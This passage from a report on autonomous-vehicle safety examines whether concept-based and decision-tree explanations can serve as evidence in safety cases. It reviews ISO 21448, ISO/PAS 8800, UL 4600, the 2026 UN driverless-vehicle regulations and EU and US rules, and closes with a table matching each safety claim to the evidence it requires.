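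CW-Net's developers call its explanations causally faithful, meaning that the displayed concepts determine the trajectory. But each concept is a number that somebody has given a name, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". If that number is often high when no vehicle has stopped, the planner is also responding to something else, and the name is misleading. One demonstration, about a concept called "close", used a variant of CW-Net whose concepts did not determine the action, so an auditor should ask which variant the car runs.

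The zero for cyclists shows that the concept failed as a cyclist detector, though it accurately described the planner, which had no information about cyclists. A dark "close to cyclist" light looks the same on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist the planner can't detect, so the safety driver could tell the difference only by looking out of the window.

A tree that uses such concepts would have the same problem. If a split tested "vehicle ahead stopped" with a precision of 23%, 77 of every 100 cars that took the "yes" branch would be braking for a vehicle that had not stopped or did not exist, even though all 100 traces would correctly show the path taken through the tree. The auditor therefore needs two figures for every concept in the tree: its precision and the share of real cases it detects. Both should be measured on labels that the developer did not use for training, with separate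 figures for rare but dangerous cases such as cyclists.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Three industry standards address much of this evidence. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. The Tempe system, which reported no failure, is a clear example. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including training data and the limits of a model. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address.

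A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, contrasts it with a rule that sets one performance figure for every vehicle to meet. None of the three standards is about explaining individual decisions, but an explanation can support an argument under any of them, as a test result can.

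The United Nations now bases its rules on the same idea. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have audited safety processes, carry out credible tests and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They must also monitor vehicles in service and fit a data recorder.

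According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark. The website Connected Automated Driving describes the safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. These summaries don't list explanations among the things a manufacturer must provide. The rules are also technology neutral, according to an expert quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), so a readable tree gets no easier route to approval than a neural network.

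As of December 2026, the new rules have little direct force. They come in two versions, because countries belong to different UN agreements:

- The Global Technical Regulation takes effect through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency, explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of it, or to give notice of why it can't.
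- UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles. Under the notification from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

The guidance on what evidence to supply is unfinished too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. The document would be a natural place for regulators to say when an explanation counts as evidence.

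The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended in March 2026, sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving explanations a role, because it requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But this requirement doesn't apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. The Commission only has to take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.

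In the United States, the relevant federal rule requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. In March, NHTSA (2026) asked to extend a streamlined version of this requirement for three years. A crash report prompts someone to ask why the car acted as it did, but the rule only requires companies to report the incident, not to explain why the policy chose that action. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from companies that test such systems on public roads.

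A proposal at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, came closest to defining a role for explanations. Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, paired predictability with explainability. Tests and simulations would support approving a car's intended behaviour, and data from the road would show its actual behaviour. The proposal is based on the case of Molly, a girl who is hit while crossing a road alone. A trace would help investigators in such a case if the data recorder kept a complete log.

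The debate about AI in vehicles is still open. A document before a UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists 23 risks, including black-box behaviour and distribution shift, where the road differs from the training data, and matches them with standards such as ISO/PAS 8800. A Dutch proposal of 22 October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would regulate AI through company processes such as change control and monitoring, without new approval for each model update. That would suit networks that developers update often. But it would also let a developer change a tree's threshold from 30 m to 26 m without any authority reviewing the change, so the company's own process would have to include the repeated checks.

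### Matching each claim to its evidence

Suppose a safety case for the repaired example tree includes the claim that the car brakes whenever avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of more than 2 m/s². A solver can prove this for the measured values. The claim about the real car also needs a justification for the 2 m/s² threshold and evidence that this tree is installed, that the measurements are accurate enough, that no other module delays the brakes, and that the brakes work. The table separates such claims so that readers don't mistakenly use evidence for one claim to support another.

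| Claim | Evidence needed | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The tree chose BRAKE in state A because of the closing speed | Logged inputs, tree version and the sufficient reason | Trace, with unnecessary conditions removed |
| The tree under review drives the car | File hash, path through the software, replayed log | Checks on the deployed software |
| The tree never changes lane at gaps of 30 m or more | The action and bounds of every leaf | Whole-tree review |
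| The tree brakes whenever the measured values require over 2 m/s² | A check of all possible inputs | Proof by a solver |
| The car won't hit a vehicle that holds its speed | Equations of motion and all starting situations in a stated range | Proof over whole drives, valid for that model |
| The measured closing speed is never more than 2.7 m/s too low | Comparison with independent measurements, including missed and relabelled objects | Perception tests |
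| "Vehicle ahead stopped" means what it says | Precision and share of real cases found, on independent labels | Tests of each concept |
| The features cover what a safe lane change depends on | List of hazards, and outcomes for other drivers | Hazard analysis and scenario tests |
| The data covers the roads where the car will drive | Logged states counted by road, weather and light | Data review, then monitoring in service |
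| The car carries out the tree's action | The tree's choice and the final command, with times | Trace together with the vehicle log |
| The reviewers can find faults in the tree | Their answers on trees with planted faults | Reader test |
| 2 m/s² is an acceptable limit | Reasons, accident data and a named person or body that accepts the risk | A decision by people, which no analysis of the tree can replace |
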